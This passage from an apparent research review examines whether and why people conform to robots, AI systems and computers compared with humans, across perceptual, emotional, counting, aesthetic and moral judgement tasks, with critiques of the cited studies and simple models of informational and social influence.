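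Over the whole session, participants gave less weight to estimates that were further from their own. When the disagreement grew by a tenth of the true distance, the weight fell by 4.4 points with the computer, 3 with the robot and 0.6 with the human. The researchers see the smaller drop with the human as a sign of normative influence, because people kept moving towards another person's estimate even when it looked unreliable. People may also be more willing to believe that another person noticed something they had missed.

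### Which comparison each experiment supports

The experiments on visual judgements support different versions of the claim that people conform "more" to robots.

| Experiment | Influence compared with no influence | Compared with humans | Hard compared with easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertz and Wiese | Low conformity to every agent | No difference found, with one pictured agent | More on hard lines |
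| Midden and colleagues | On hard lines only | Less on easy lines, not tested on hard ones | More on hard lines |
| Shiomi and Hagita, 2016 | More errors, but matches not compared with solo answers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shiomi and Hagita, 2019 | No solo group | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou | Very little, on easy lines | No human group | Not tested |
| Kyrlitsias and colleagues | Clear, but measured against a group that answered correctly | No human group | Only by comparison with the 2018 study |
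| Zonca and colleagues | Clear | More than to an unseen human | Not tested |

Coppolino Perfumi and colleagues are not in the table because their students believed that the group was human.

The best support for the idea that difficulty increases conformity to artificial agents comes from Hertz and Wiese and from Midden and colleagues. Both used pictures on screens or plain computers, not physical robots. Only Zonca and colleagues found that people followed a robot more than a human, but they used a single level of difficulty, so their result can't show that difficulty was the reason.

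The New Zealand experiment did include all the necessary groups, but its robots had no significant effect, even on the ambiguous lines. Those lines may not have been hard enough, or participants may have stopped trusting robots that kept giving wrong answers. To test these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with robots that are usually right and with lines that people working alone often get wrong.

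## Reading emotions and doing sums with machines

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) write in *More Isn't Always Better*, a study of advice from several AI systems, that people conform less to robots and virtual avatars than to humans on simple perceptual tasks. They add that "in high-uncertainty tasks such as emotion estimation, informational conformity toward robots becomes stronger". Emotion estimation means judging what someone feels, for instance from their face. The claim sounds plausible, because faces can be hard to read and unsure people have more to learn from others. But people also need to believe that a robot can read faces, and the experiments cited for the claim suggest that many doubt it.

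### The four cited papers

Tsuchiya and Baba cite four papers for this sentence, two of which used lines rather than emotions. One of these two, the New Zealand experiment, supports the first half of the sentence because its participants followed humans but not robots. The other, Shiomi and Hagita's 2016 experiment with synchronised robots, supports neither half because it had no human group and only one level of difficulty.

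The claim about emotions therefore depends on the other two papers, both co-written by the psychologist Eva Wiese. In the first, *Trust in Automated Agents* (2016), Smith, Allaham and Wiese gave people a social task, judging emotions from the eye region of a face, and an analytical task, solving mathematical problems. Participants worked with a human, an avatar or a computer. How often they complied depended on how much expertise they expected that kind of agent to have in the task. None of the agents was a robot, so the study applies to robots only by analogy.

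In the second, *Under Pressure* (2018), Hertz and Wiese compared groups of humans, robots and computers, again on a social task and an analytical one. People conformed more on the analytical task, where the kind of group made little difference. On the social task, they conformed more when the group was more human-like. People therefore conformed to robots about as much as to humans on the analytical task and less on the social one, nearly the opposite of what the sentence suggests.

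The sentence may come from confusing two comparisons, though this is only a guess. On the social task, conformity rose from less human-like groups to more human-like ones, and a reader could easily misremember this as a rise from other tasks to the social task. Hertz and Wiese's 2016 experiment would have been better evidence that uncertainty matters, because people followed agents more after seeing lines for less time. Tsuchiya and Baba also cite that experiment, but to support the idea that people may conform more in unfamiliar domains.

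### Mixing humans and computers

A third experiment by the same research group, reported in *Mixing It Up* (Hertz, Shaw and colleagues, 2019), assigned each participant to one of five groups with different proportions of humans and computers. Everyone did a social task and an analytical task with their group. The researchers chose these tasks because people might expect humans to be better at the first and computers at the second.

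People again conformed more on the analytical task. On the social task, they conformed more when the group contained more humans, but on the analytical task the proportion of humans had no detectable effect.

The difference between the two tasks doesn't tell us much about uncertainty, because they differ in more than difficulty, and either could be harder depending on the sums and faces used. If the sums were harder, people may have conformed more on them simply because they were less sure of the answers. If the faces were harder, the result counts strongly against the claim that uncertainty increases conformity. Hertz and colleagues measured conformity as the share of critical trials on which people gave the group's answer, and more of these matches occur by chance on a harder task. If that task was the faces, chance would have inflated conformity on them, yet conformity was still lower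 than on the sums.

Difficulty can't explain the effect of the number of humans, since everyone did the same social task. Hertz and colleagues suggest expertise is the likely reason, but social pressure could produce the same pattern. Suppose people think humans and computers are equally good at both tasks, and a correct answer is worth V to them, agreeing with humans 0.3V and agreeing with computers 0.05V. Suppose also that, after hearing the group, someone is 60 per cent sure of their answer about a face but only 30 per cent sure of their sum. In the social-cost model, yielding on the face lowers the expected value of their answer by 0.2V, so they yield to the humans but not to the computers. On the sum they yield to both, because they now think the group is probably right. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the social task with final answers hidden from the group.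 The humans' greater influence should shrink if it comes from social pressure but remain if it comes from expertise.

Masjutin and colleagues' participants may have conformed most to mixed groups because they saw agreement between humans and machines as better evidence than agreement among machines alone. If people reasoned this way about sums, Hertz and colleagues should have found more conformity to mixed groups than to groups of computers on the analytical task. They did not, but their experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

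### What people think machines are good at

Agent-task fit is how well people believe a kind of agent suits a task. Uncertainty gives people a reason to look for evidence outside their own judgement, and agent-task fit affects whose answer they accept as evidence. A person who can't tell whether a face shows fear or surprise may want help but still ignore a computer's answer if they believe computers are bad at reading emotions.

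Research on advice finds similar beliefs. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of 120 articles by Baines, Dalal and colleagues, reports that people may consider human advisers more competent at judging emotions and AI advisers more competent at technical or mathematical tasks. The review bases this partly on Hertz's research, so it is not wholly independent support. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that consumers often assume algorithms do worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

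People seem to hold such beliefs about robots before they have seen one give an answer. Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018), in *Mind in the Machine*, asked 34 students to rate their expectations of a robot on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 6.65 for the capacity to plan and act, and 3.29 for the capacity to sense and feel. Recognising an emotion doesn't strictly require having one, but people may well doubt that a machine without feelings could read the emotion in a face.

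### Adding agent-task fit to the model

The log-odds model can include agent-task fit if the accuracy people assume an agent has depends on the task. With one agent, two possible answers and no social pressure, people should again switch to the agent's answer when that assumed accuracy is higher than their confidence in their own answer.

People differ in how sure they are. If their confidence is spread evenly between a lowest value L and a highest value H, and they all assume that the agent's accuracy is r, somewhere between the two, then

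share who switch = (r − L) / (H − L)

The table uses invented figures. Confidence ranges from 50 to 100 per cent on ordinary faces, from 50 to 80 per cent on harder faces, and from 70 to 100 per cent on sums. Everyone thinks all three agents get 90 per cent of sums right.

| Agent | Assumed accuracy on faces | Switch on ordinary faces | Switch on harder faces | Switch on sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
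| Computer | 55% | 10% | 17% | 67% |
| Robot | 60% | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| Human | 75% | 50% | 83% | 67% |

These people are less sure about faces than about sums, but they follow the robot more than three times as often on sums. Although the model includes no social pressure, it reproduces the main pattern in *Under Pressure*, with more conformity on the analytical task and a difference between agents only on the social one.

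The uncertainty prediction still holds within the emotion task. When the faces are harder to read, the share of people who follow the robot rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The share who follow the human rises more, from 50 to 83 per cent, so the gap between them widens from 30 to 50 percentage points.

Even the rise from 20 to 33 per cent depends on people still believing that the robot is 60 per cent accurate on the harder faces. If the faces are harder because the pictures are blurred, people may expect the blur to affect the robot's camera too. If they think it is only 55 per cent accurate on those faces, just 17 per cent will switch, fewer than on the ordinary faces.

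Agent-task fit doesn't fully explain the results on the sums. If people think computers are better than humans at mathematics, they should follow computers more on the analytical task, but neither experiment with groups found this. This problem doesn't arise in the table, where every agent has the same accuracy.

One explanation is that a group of humans offers more independent evidence. Suppose someone is 85 per cent sure of a sum and three people, each with an assumed accuracy of 85 per cent, separately reach a different answer. The person's confidence should fall to 3 per cent. If three computers running the same program disagree instead, with an assumed accuracy of 98 per cent, it should fall to 10 per cent. The three people are stronger evidence even though each is much less accurate than the program, but the person should yield to either group. Social pressure from the humans might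 also have made up for their lower expertise.

### A robot judging weights and a robot judging discounts

Like Wiese and her colleagues, Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015) found that a machine had less influence on a social task. In *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, 56 adults answered questions with the humanoid robot iCub, the same model that Zonca and colleagues later used for estimating distances. Some questions were functional, such as which of two slightly different objects was heavier. Others were social, such as which item was most suitable in a particular situation. The researchers intended both kinds of question to leave people unsure.

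Participants conformed to the robot's answer 31.5 per cent of the time on functional questions and 19.9 per cent of the time on social ones. The social questions were not about emotions. The experiment also had no human partner for comparison, so people might have kept their own view about a suitable item whoever disagreed with them. Still, the result suggests that uncertainty alone is not enough to make people follow a robot. Gaudiello and colleagues expected people to assume that a robot has sensors that measure the physical world more precisely than a human can, but such sensors would not help a robot decide what belongs in a child's swimming bag.

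The few people who followed iCub on social questions followed it less on functional ones. If some people found it awkward to contradict the robot, they should have conformed on both. In the New Zealand experiment, people who followed the human actors on one task tended to follow them on the other. The lack of this tendency with iCub slightly favours an informational explanation. It also made no difference whether the robot was a collaborator or a competitor, which slightly favours the same explanation because people should care more about agreeing with a collaborator.

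Lefkeli and colleagues tried to vary the apparent abilities of a single robot, Cozmo, which is small and can display facial expressions. Depending on the condition, Cozmo behaved as if it had more or less ability to plan and more or less ability to feel. The 49 students who worked with it did two tasks. In one, they decided which of two price tags had the larger percentage discount, a sum with a correct answer. In the other, they chose which of two colours or designs they preferred. On seven of ten trials in each task, Cozmo recommended the option they had not chosen, and they could then change their choice.

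Students changed their preferences more often for the robot that displayed more feeling. The first analysis found no reliable effects on the discount questions. The researchers then analysed the 34 students who had rated their expectations, taking those ratings into account. Among these students, a robot that displayed planning and little feeling changed more answers than one that displayed neither or both. Agent-task fit predicts this pattern, because an unemotional robot seems well suited to sums, while one with feelings seems a better judge of taste.

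The evidence is weak, though. Students did not rate the "planning" robot as any better at planning than the other one, so a belief about planning can't easily explain the difference on the discounts. The effect of feeling on preferences disappeared when the researchers took expectations into account. The paper also reports 28 degrees of freedom for the first analysis, when a sample of 49 students in four conditions should leave 45.

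### When people trusted an AI more than a person about faces

In one large experiment on emotions, machines influenced people's judgements more than other people did. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people 12 faces at once for half a second and asked whether the faces looked, on average, more sad or more happy. Each set had a correct answer because the researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy expressions. The task was hard, and people working alone were right only 63 per cent of the time.

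In the main part of the experiment, four groups of 50 people each judged 300 sets of faces. After each judgement, they saw an answer from either an AI system or a human who had done the task, and could change their own. The researchers told two groups the true source and swapped the labels for the other two. The table gives the switch rate when the two answers differed.

| True source of the answers | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a human |
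|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Human | 31.8% | 11.3% |

In a separate test, people who could reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer changed their own on 4 per cent of trials. Both sources therefore had some influence, but people followed an AI almost three times as often as a human when the labels were accurate. Most of this difference came from the label. Labelling human answers as an AI's raised the switch rate by about 21 percentage points, while replacing human answers with an AI's under the same label raised it by at most 6 points.

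The researchers had trained the AI on people's own imperfect judgements, and it was right 66 per cent of the time, which is not much better than a person. If someone is 63 per cent sure of an answer, disagreement from the AI should reduce their confidence to 47 per cent, and disagreement from a person as accurate as they are should reduce it to 50 per cent. That difference is far too small to justify following the AI three times as often as the human, so participants were responding to what they believed about AI.

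This result seems to conflict with *Under Pressure*, but the tasks require different abilities. Averaging 12 faces in half a second is more like counting than working out what a friend is feeling. A computer could plausibly process 12 pictures in that time, but it is hard to believe that another person could. The instructions also described the AI as an algorithm trained for the task, which suggested that it was competent. Agent-task fit can therefore explain both results if we define the task more narrowly than "emotions". This makes the idea harder to refute, since one can always redescribe a task after seeing the result. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people before the experiment how accurate they expect each source to be.

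Glickman and Sharot also found signs that people had accepted the AI's judgements and were not just deferring to them. The biased AI called about 65 per cent of the sets sad, although only half were. Participants called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad before they saw any of its answers. While working with it, they called 56.3 per cent sad in their first answers, rising to 61.4 per cent by the last block. They gave each first answer before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they could not have been copying it. People who worked with a human under the correct label did not become more biased, but their partners were also much less biased than the AI. When the researchers swapped the labels, participants became more biased in both groups, so both the AI's answers and its reputation seem to have contributed.

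*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) suggests that people doubt some emotional abilities of machines more than others. Participants rated empathic advice written by humans or an AI, which was labelled, not always truthfully, as coming from one or the other. When AI-written advice had an AI label instead of a human one, its average rating for emotional empathy (sharing a feeling) fell from 3.39 to 3.05, while its rating for cognitive empathy (understanding a feeling) fell only from 4.22 to 4.13. People may think that a machine can recognise sadness without feeling it, in which case they could accept its opinion of a face and still not want its sympathy. However, participants only rated written advice and did not have to change an answer.

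An AI's estimates can also affect how people see a particular person. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, viewers watched a video of someone showing negative expressions and behaviour, and saw an AI's estimate of that person's emotions. Their impressions became more negative after a negative estimate and more positive after a positive one. The shifts were small, and impressions before and after the estimates did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

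### Which version of the emotion claim survives

People sometimes follow machines when judging emotions. Glickman and Sharot provide good evidence of this because they measured how often people change their minds without seeing another answer. Their participants found the task difficult, saw the AI's opinion, and came to share its bias. This fits the informational influence that Tsuchiya and Baba describe, although the source was an AI system on a screen, not a robot.

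Both experiments with groups found more conformity on the analytical task, so the evidence does not support the stronger claim that people conform more to machines on emotions than on other tasks. Glickman and Sharot did not test this claim, because they did not compare switch rates on the faces with those on an easier judgement. Whether people follow machines more than humans when judging emotions depends on the task and on how the experimenter describes the machine.

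A more defensible claim is that people follow a machine more when they are less sure of their own answer, as long as they think the machine can do the task. Hertz and Wiese's line task supports the role of uncertainty, and the comparisons between social and analytical tasks support the role of perceived competence. None of these experiments varied both uncertainty and perceived competence in the same emotion task, for example by showing clear and blurred faces to people who had read either a good or a bad report of a robot's accuracy.

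Beliefs about what machines can do may also have changed since Smith, Hertz and Wiese ran their experiments. Baines and colleagues consider how long findings about AI advice will hold as the technology improves. Someone who doubted in 2016 that a computer could read a face may have since used a chatbot that discusses feelings fluently. If so, the human advantage on social tasks could shrink or reverse even though the faces are no harder to read.

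## Factual estimates and matters of opinion

Someone may be unsure how many people are in a crowd, or which of two words better describes a painting. The first question has a correct answer that anyone could check by counting the people in a clear photograph, while the second can't be checked and may not have a correct answer. Psychologists call the first kind of task objective and the second subjective. A common expectation is that AI will sway people more than humans do on objective tasks and less on subjective ones.

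The usual measures of task uncertainty suit objective tasks better than subjective ones. Opinions have no errors to count, and people's answers can vary widely even if everyone is sure. For example, half of a group may be certain that a painting is sad and the other half certain that it is peaceful. A task can therefore be subjective without being uncertain.

### Counting dots and crowds

Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022), in *Social influences in the digital era*, ran one online experiment on factual estimates and one on matters of opinion. In the first, 156 people estimated the number of white dots in eight pictures. Each picture had between 138 and 288 dots and was shown for seven seconds, too short a time to count them. People first estimated alone. They then saw each picture again, followed by one estimate labelled as an AI's and one labelled as a human's, and gave a new estimate.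 The AI and the human were equally inaccurate, as one was always 15 per cent too high and the other 15 per cent too low. The researchers swapped the directions for about half of the participants.

The measure of conformity was the distance between a participant's estimate and the source's, divided by the participant's estimate, so a smaller distance means more conformity. Suppose a picture has 200 dots, the AI estimates 230 and the human estimates 170. A participant who answers 210 is at a distance of 20/210, or about 0.10, from the AI and 40/210, or about 0.19, from the human. The average distances were 0.26 from the AI and 0.31 from the human, a small but statistically significant difference (0.20 standard deviations). Afterwards, 121 of the 156 participants said the AI had been more accurate.

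Participants then estimated the dots a third time with no other answers in view. On average, these estimates were 35 dots higher than their first ones if they had seen the AI overestimate, and 16 higher if they had seen it underestimate. Each group had seen one source overestimate and the other underestimate, so the difference suggests that the AI's answers had a more lasting effect than the human's.

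The AI could have had more influence because the opinion of a single anonymous stranger is weak evidence. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) compared an algorithm with a much stronger human source. In three online experiments with about 1,500 people, participants guessed the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. Each easy photograph was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. After a first guess, participants saw advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. They could then revise their guess, and the researchers measured how far they moved toward the advice as a fraction of the gap between it and their first guess.

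In the first experiment, the advice was always the correct number, and on easy pictures people gave the algorithm's advice 0.11 more weight than the crowd's. In the second experiment, everyone received both kinds of advice. There was no reliable difference on easy pictures, but people relied more on the algorithm on hard ones. The extra weight that the algorithm gained on hard pictures was small but consistent, between 0.035 and 0.038 in all three experiments. By comparison, difficulty by itself raised the weight people gave to advice by 0.08 to 0.15 in the first experiment, depending on the analysis.

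Precision weighting is one possible explanation. Someone who struggles to count the people in a packed stadium may assume that 5,000 other people struggled too, but that a program did not. Bogert and colleagues did not ask participants whether they assumed this.

Unlike most of the robot experiments, these varied both the source of the advice and the difficulty of a single task. They support the claim that people rely more on machines, relative to humans, as a task gets harder, at least for counting algorithms. However, no participants revised a guess without seeing advice. Because the advice in the first two experiments was correct, anyone whose second guess improved for another reason would have seemed to follow it. That could exaggerate the effect of difficulty, but not the difference between the two labels. Bogert and colleagues also mention two earlier studies with conflicting results.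 In one, difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithms, and in the other, people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the correct number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, and the drop was larger for the algorithm (about 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). Information about accuracy can weaken a preference for humans. Zhong and colleagues found that people gave human clinicians more weight than equally accurate AI ones. But human advice had no more influence than AI advice in their second experiment, where the advisers differed in accuracy and participants had information about each source's accuracy.

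### Choosing words for pictures

For their subjective experiment, Riva and colleagues used eight pictures from Dixit, the card game that Salomons and colleagues had adapted for their robots. Each picture came with two concepts, such as "serenity" and "freedom". The researchers chose at random which concept to label as an AI's description and which as a human's. The 102 participants rated each picture on an 11-point scale that ran from one concept to the other.

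On average, their answers were 4.74 points from the human's concept and 5.26 from the AI's. The two distances always add up to 10, so the average answer was only about a quarter of a point from the middle of the scale, on the human's side. The difference was statistically significant and about as large in standardised terms (0.23) as the AI's advantage with the dots. Because the labels were random, the difference can't be due to the human's concepts fitting the pictures better.

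The two experiments are consistent with agent-task fit, but they are weaker evidence of a reversal than they seem. Participants in the second experiment did not first give their own answer, so we don't know whether anyone changed their mind. The experiments also used different people and scales, and the researchers did not test directly whether the AI's advantage depended on the task. When they asked participants which source had been more accurate with the pictures, 45 chose the human, 29 the AI and 28 neither, which was not significantly different from an even split.

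Showing the two sources side by side may also have made people more aware of the difference between them. Riva and colleagues point out that participants in Salomons and colleagues' 2021 game thought the robots were about as good at it as they were. That game had no other human players to compare the robots with.

### What an opinion can be evidence of

Informational influence is harder to understand when a question has no correct answer, because it is not obvious what another person's answer would be evidence of.

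People may think there is a right answer even though nobody can check it, as many do about moral questions. They may also be trying to work out how most people would describe a picture. Another person's answer then gives them one example, and an AI's answer is useful if the AI has learned how people use words. Or they may be unsure of their own taste and use someone else's reaction to predict what they would think after a longer look.

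People can also learn from the reasons behind an opinion. Riva and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Lucas and colleagues. People ranked ten artworks by importance, discussed them briefly with an artificial agent and could then change their ranking. The agent changed people's minds with informational tactics but not with normative ones. Even if no ranking is correct, a good argument can draw attention to something a person had overlooked.

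The weighting formula can account for differences in taste. Suppose someone rates a painting on a ten-point scale, and their first reaction typically differs by 1 point from what they would conclude after more thought. A second person knows their own opinion equally well, but the two people's tastes typically differ by 2 points. As a guide to the first person's considered opinion, the second person's rating has a squared error of 1² + 2² = 5, so the first person should give it a weight of 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17. On a factual question, where taste plays no part, the weight would be 0.5. If people think an AI's taste differs from theirs by 3 points, they should give its rating a weight of only 0.09.

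This gives two predictions. People should conform less on matters of opinion than on matters of fact, even if they are equally unsure about both. They should also prefer human opinions to an AI's if they think humans are more likely to share their taste. Making a task subjective is a poor way to test whether uncertainty increases conformity, because it also makes other people's answers less relevant.

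### Both kinds of task in one experiment

In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) gave the same 354 adults in South Korea both kinds of task. They randomly assigned 167 to see opinions from AI services and 187 to see opinions from humans. Everyone made eight judgements on ten-point scales. The objective ones included the number of blue shapes in an image and the length of a person's arm in a photograph. The subjective ones included a person's decision style and the theme of an artwork. After each first answer, participants saw four similar opinions, rated how credible each one was, and answered again. Both groups saw the same numbers, and only the names and icons beside them differed.

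The researchers calculated conformity from the distance between the person's answer and the average of the four opinions, M:

conformity = (|first answer − M| − |second answer − M|) / (|first answer − M| + |second answer − M|)

Suppose a person first answers 3 and the four opinions average 7.2, so the first distance is 4.2.

| Second answer | Distance from 7.2 | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | −0.11 |
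| 3 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.91 |

The index is zero for someone who doesn't move, negative for someone who moves away and close to 1 for someone who adopts the others' view. It differs from the weight w in the earlier formula. Someone who moves halfway has a weight of 0.5 but an index of 0.33.

Participants conformed less on subjective tasks than on objective ones, as the taste argument predicts. They also conformed more to AI than to humans, by an estimated 0.06 on the index for objective tasks and about 0.03 for subjective ones. Riva and colleagues' results suggest that people would conform more to humans on subjective tasks, but Lee and colleagues found no significant evidence that the difference between AI and humans depended on the type of task (p = 0.238).

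The type of task may still make a difference. The 95 per cent interval for the change in AI's advantage runs from an increase of 0.02 to a decrease of 0.09, and a true decrease of 0.09 would put humans ahead by about 0.03 on subjective tasks. The experiment is therefore compatible with a small reversal but provides no positive evidence for one.

When Lee and colleagues looked at narrower categories of task, people conformed significantly more to AI only when counting shapes. The difference was not significant for estimating arm length and other human measurements, or for either kind of subjective task. This analysis was exploratory, but it agrees with the results for dots and crowds, which also came from counting tasks. "Objective" may be too broad a category if people trust machines to count things but not to judge the length of an arm. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may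 also have differed in difficulty and ambiguity, which they did not measure.

### Feeling excluded

Before the judgements began, Lee and colleagues also asked participants how often other people ignored or excluded them. Earlier research had found that excluded people imitate and conform more, apparently to regain acceptance. If people conform to humans partly to belong, and AI can't offer belonging, exclusion should increase conformity to humans more than conformity to AI.

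People who reported more exclusion conformed less to AI, but exclusion was almost unrelated to conformity to humans. The difference between these two associations was statistically significant (p = 0.025), and a separate loneliness questionnaire produced the same pattern.

Lee and colleagues cautiously suggest that people treat AI more as a source of information than as company, so those who want company have less use for it. This would explain why exclusion did not increase conformity to AI, but not why conformity fell. A person who expects no friendship from an AI can still use its estimate of the number of blue shapes. Something else must have made excluded people discount the AI's answers. General distrust seems an unlikely cause, because it should have reduced conformity to humans as well.

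The human group shows little sign of a social motive either. The researchers suspect that a name and an icon gave participants no real chance of being accepted. That is plausible, but it also means the experiment was poorly suited to detecting normative influence from anyone.

Another limitation is that the researchers relied on participants' own reports of exclusion instead of causing it. People who feel excluded may also differ from others in their health, income or experience with AI services, and any of these could explain why they conformed less to AI. To test whether exclusion itself reduces conformity to AI, researchers could randomly assign some people to be left out, for instance in an online ball game where the other players stop passing to them, and then show everyone the same opinions.

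### Judging strangers' character

Moral judgements are a harder case because people can hold them firmly without being able to prove them. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, had people read 20 short descriptions of mildly bad behaviour, such as a man talking loudly on the phone in a cinema, and decide whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. Participants first answered privately online, then about two weeks later answered again after three others, who always contradicted their original judgement.

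In the first study, 103 students in Poland answered aloud after three human confederates and changed 43 per cent of their judgements. In the second, 138 students in Britain sat in virtual reality with three avatars, whose answers appeared as text on a whiteboard. Participants changed 30 per cent of their judgements when they thought humans controlled the avatars and 26 per cent when they thought AI did. This difference was not statistically significant, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 9 percentage points fewer changes with AI to 1 percentage point more.

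Neither study had a control group that answered twice without hearing anyone else, so we don't know how many of these judgements would have changed anyway. The researchers had chosen borderline behaviour, about which people might easily change their minds. They argue that moral judgements are fairly stable, citing correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7 over about a week. But with a correlation of 0.65, about 27 per cent of answers would change with no group present, assuming that people's underlying ratings are normally distributed and that they call the upper half good and the lower half bad. That is close to the rates with the avatars. The figure would be lower for behaviour on which most people agreed.

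Bocian and colleagues' statistical test gives some evidence that the avatars influenced people. If people only wavered, about as many should change from "good" to "bad" as from "bad" to "good". But for 12 or 13 of the 20 descriptions, depending on who supposedly controlled the avatars, significantly more people changed in one direction than in the other. A group that always disagrees would cause this whenever most people start out with the same opinion. The evidence is indirect, though, because people might also be kinder or harsher in public than in private.

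The higher rate with real people is easier to attribute to influence, because both studies used the same 20 descriptions, so wavering should have been similar. But besides who was present, the studies also differed in country and in how people answered.

Bocian and colleagues think the influence was mainly informational. They argue that people conformed less when judging breaches of ordinary social norms, which were probably clearer than the moral cases, and that participants were unlikely to want an AI's acceptance. The first argument is weak because participants in Poland conformed just as little when the person they were judging had harmed someone, and the researchers did not measure the ambiguity of either kind of case. In the second, they assume that people do not respond to computers as they do to other people, contrary to the "computers are social actors" hypothesis. Participants in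 the AI condition had also heard that an engineering department wanted to test its new algorithms, so some may have agreed with the avatars to help the test succeed.

### Two robots and a choice of keywords

In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) used physical robots in a task about human values. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhat robots, which are heads with a face projected from inside. In each of 21 rounds, the participant saw a set of images meant to represent a value and chose one of two keywords for it. The robots then announced their choices aloud, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The team had selected the images with a survey of 60 people, who tended to find both keywords about equally suitable.

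The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Robots that disagreed with the participant | Rounds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87 | 0 |
| One | 204 | 4 (2%) |
| Both | 66 | 15 (23%) |

People also took about 1.4 seconds longer to confirm or change their answer when both robots disagreed than when only one did.

The log-odds model predicts the difference between one robot disagreeing and both disagreeing. When only one disagreed, the other agreed with the participant, so two equally reliable robots would cancel each other out. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure of a keyword and thinks each robot is right 60 per cent of the time. They should stay 60 per cent sure if the robots split, but drop to 40 per cent if both disagree. Social pressure would produce the same pattern, since Asch found that a single ally made it much easier to resist the group.

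More surprisingly, people kept their first answer in about three quarters of the rounds in which both robots disagreed with them. If the two keywords seemed equally good, even slight evidence or awkwardness should have changed their answer. Participants may have thought that the robots had little to tell them about values, or wanted to stand by their first answer. We can't tell whether they would have yielded more to humans, because the experiment had no human group.

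The researchers also made the robots appear to have different abilities. Between rounds, one robot related images to human experience, for example by talking about how wonderful it is to be cared for, while the other commented only on features such as the colours. Most participants recognised which robot seemed to understand values better, but they did not follow it significantly more often. This is weak evidence against agent-task fit, since people changed their answer only four times when a single robot disagreed.

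### A robot that argues for a wrong answer

The robots in these experiments mostly stated an opinion without arguing for it. González-Oliveras and colleagues instead had a Furhat robot defend a wrong answer to a problem that the participants knew how to solve. Twenty-two secondary school students in Sweden each worked with the robot on a three-part geometry problem based on material from their mathematics class. In the last part, one angle was twice as large as another, but the robot insisted that it was four times as large. A hidden operator chose the robot's replies from a prepared list.

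Every student showed some knowledge of the correct solution during the session, for instance by naming the right theorem, and 21 of them did so before the robot first disagreed. Even so, three accepted the robot's answer immediately and 11 did after a debate. Eight resisted to the end. The table compares the students who debated the robot, using measurements from before the disagreement. The first three rows are scores from 0 to 1.

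| | Persuaded (11) | Resisted (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own mathematical ability | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Frequent use of AI assistants | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Preference for human-like robots | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Share of time spent looking at the task | 81% | 92% |

Students who resisted also took longer to reply when the robot first contradicted them, averaging 3.7 seconds compared with 2.2. People who are confident in their own ability should be less susceptible to informational influence. Frequent users of AI assistants may have assumed that the robot was probably right.

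But the two groups had given the robot's mathematical knowledge the same average rating at the start, 0.75 out of 1. Their ratings diverged only after the debate, when the persuaded students trusted the robot more and the others trusted it less. Competence ratings that people give only at the end of an experiment, as in Zonca and colleagues' first study, may therefore result partly from conformity.

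The study was exploratory and had only 22 students, so any of these associations could be partly due to chance. Nineteen of the students were male, and all came from one class. There was no human partner for comparison, and a classmate making the same arguments might have persuaded just as many. Some students may also have given in to end the discussion, particularly since two experimenters were in the room. The robot's arguments probably mattered too. For example, it correctly pointed out that two angles in the diagram were equal, then drew the wrong conclusion. Students who had known what to do could become unsure during the conversation, so their knowledge beforehand doesn't fully measure how uncertain they were when they gave in.

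In a related experiment, the same researchers varied how certain the robot seemed. In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 students discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with an autonomous robot, which was right about six and wrong about two. Students agreed with it 94.4 per cent of the time when it seemed certain, 82.6 per cent when it seemed neutral and 71.4 per cent when it seemed uncertain. The researchers varied its certainty only on statements it was right about, and many students would have agreed with it on those anyway, so these figures do not show how often a confident robot can mislead people.

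The robot was wrong only on the two easiest questions, where it always behaved neutrally. Students with more experience of large language models were especially likely to follow it on these questions. The geometry study found the same association in a smaller group and on a different subject. Neither study shows that using AI makes people more compliant, since students who already trust machines may also use them more.

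## What makes an artificial agent exert social pressure

A person feels social pressure to agree with a machine only if they suspect that it notices their answer, that it would think worse of them for disagreeing, and that its opinion matters. Its opinion could matter because they see the machine as part of their group, or because it could reject them or treat them worse later.

In the social-cost model, N is the social gain from agreeing. One simple way to break it down is

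N = a × j × c

where a is the probability that the machine notices the disagreement, j is the probability that it then thinks worse of the person, and c is what that would cost them. Both probabilities are the person's own guesses. Suppose c is 0.5V, where V is the value of being right. With a human who certainly notices and has a 60 per cent chance of thinking worse of them, N is 0.3V. With a robot that has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and a 20 per cent chance of minding, N is 0.05V.

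If an experimenter makes it obvious that the robot notices, N doubles to 0.1V, but only people whose remaining confidence is between 52.5 and 55 per cent would change their answer. An experiment that varies one condition can therefore find no effect because another condition is close to zero, even though the varied condition matters.

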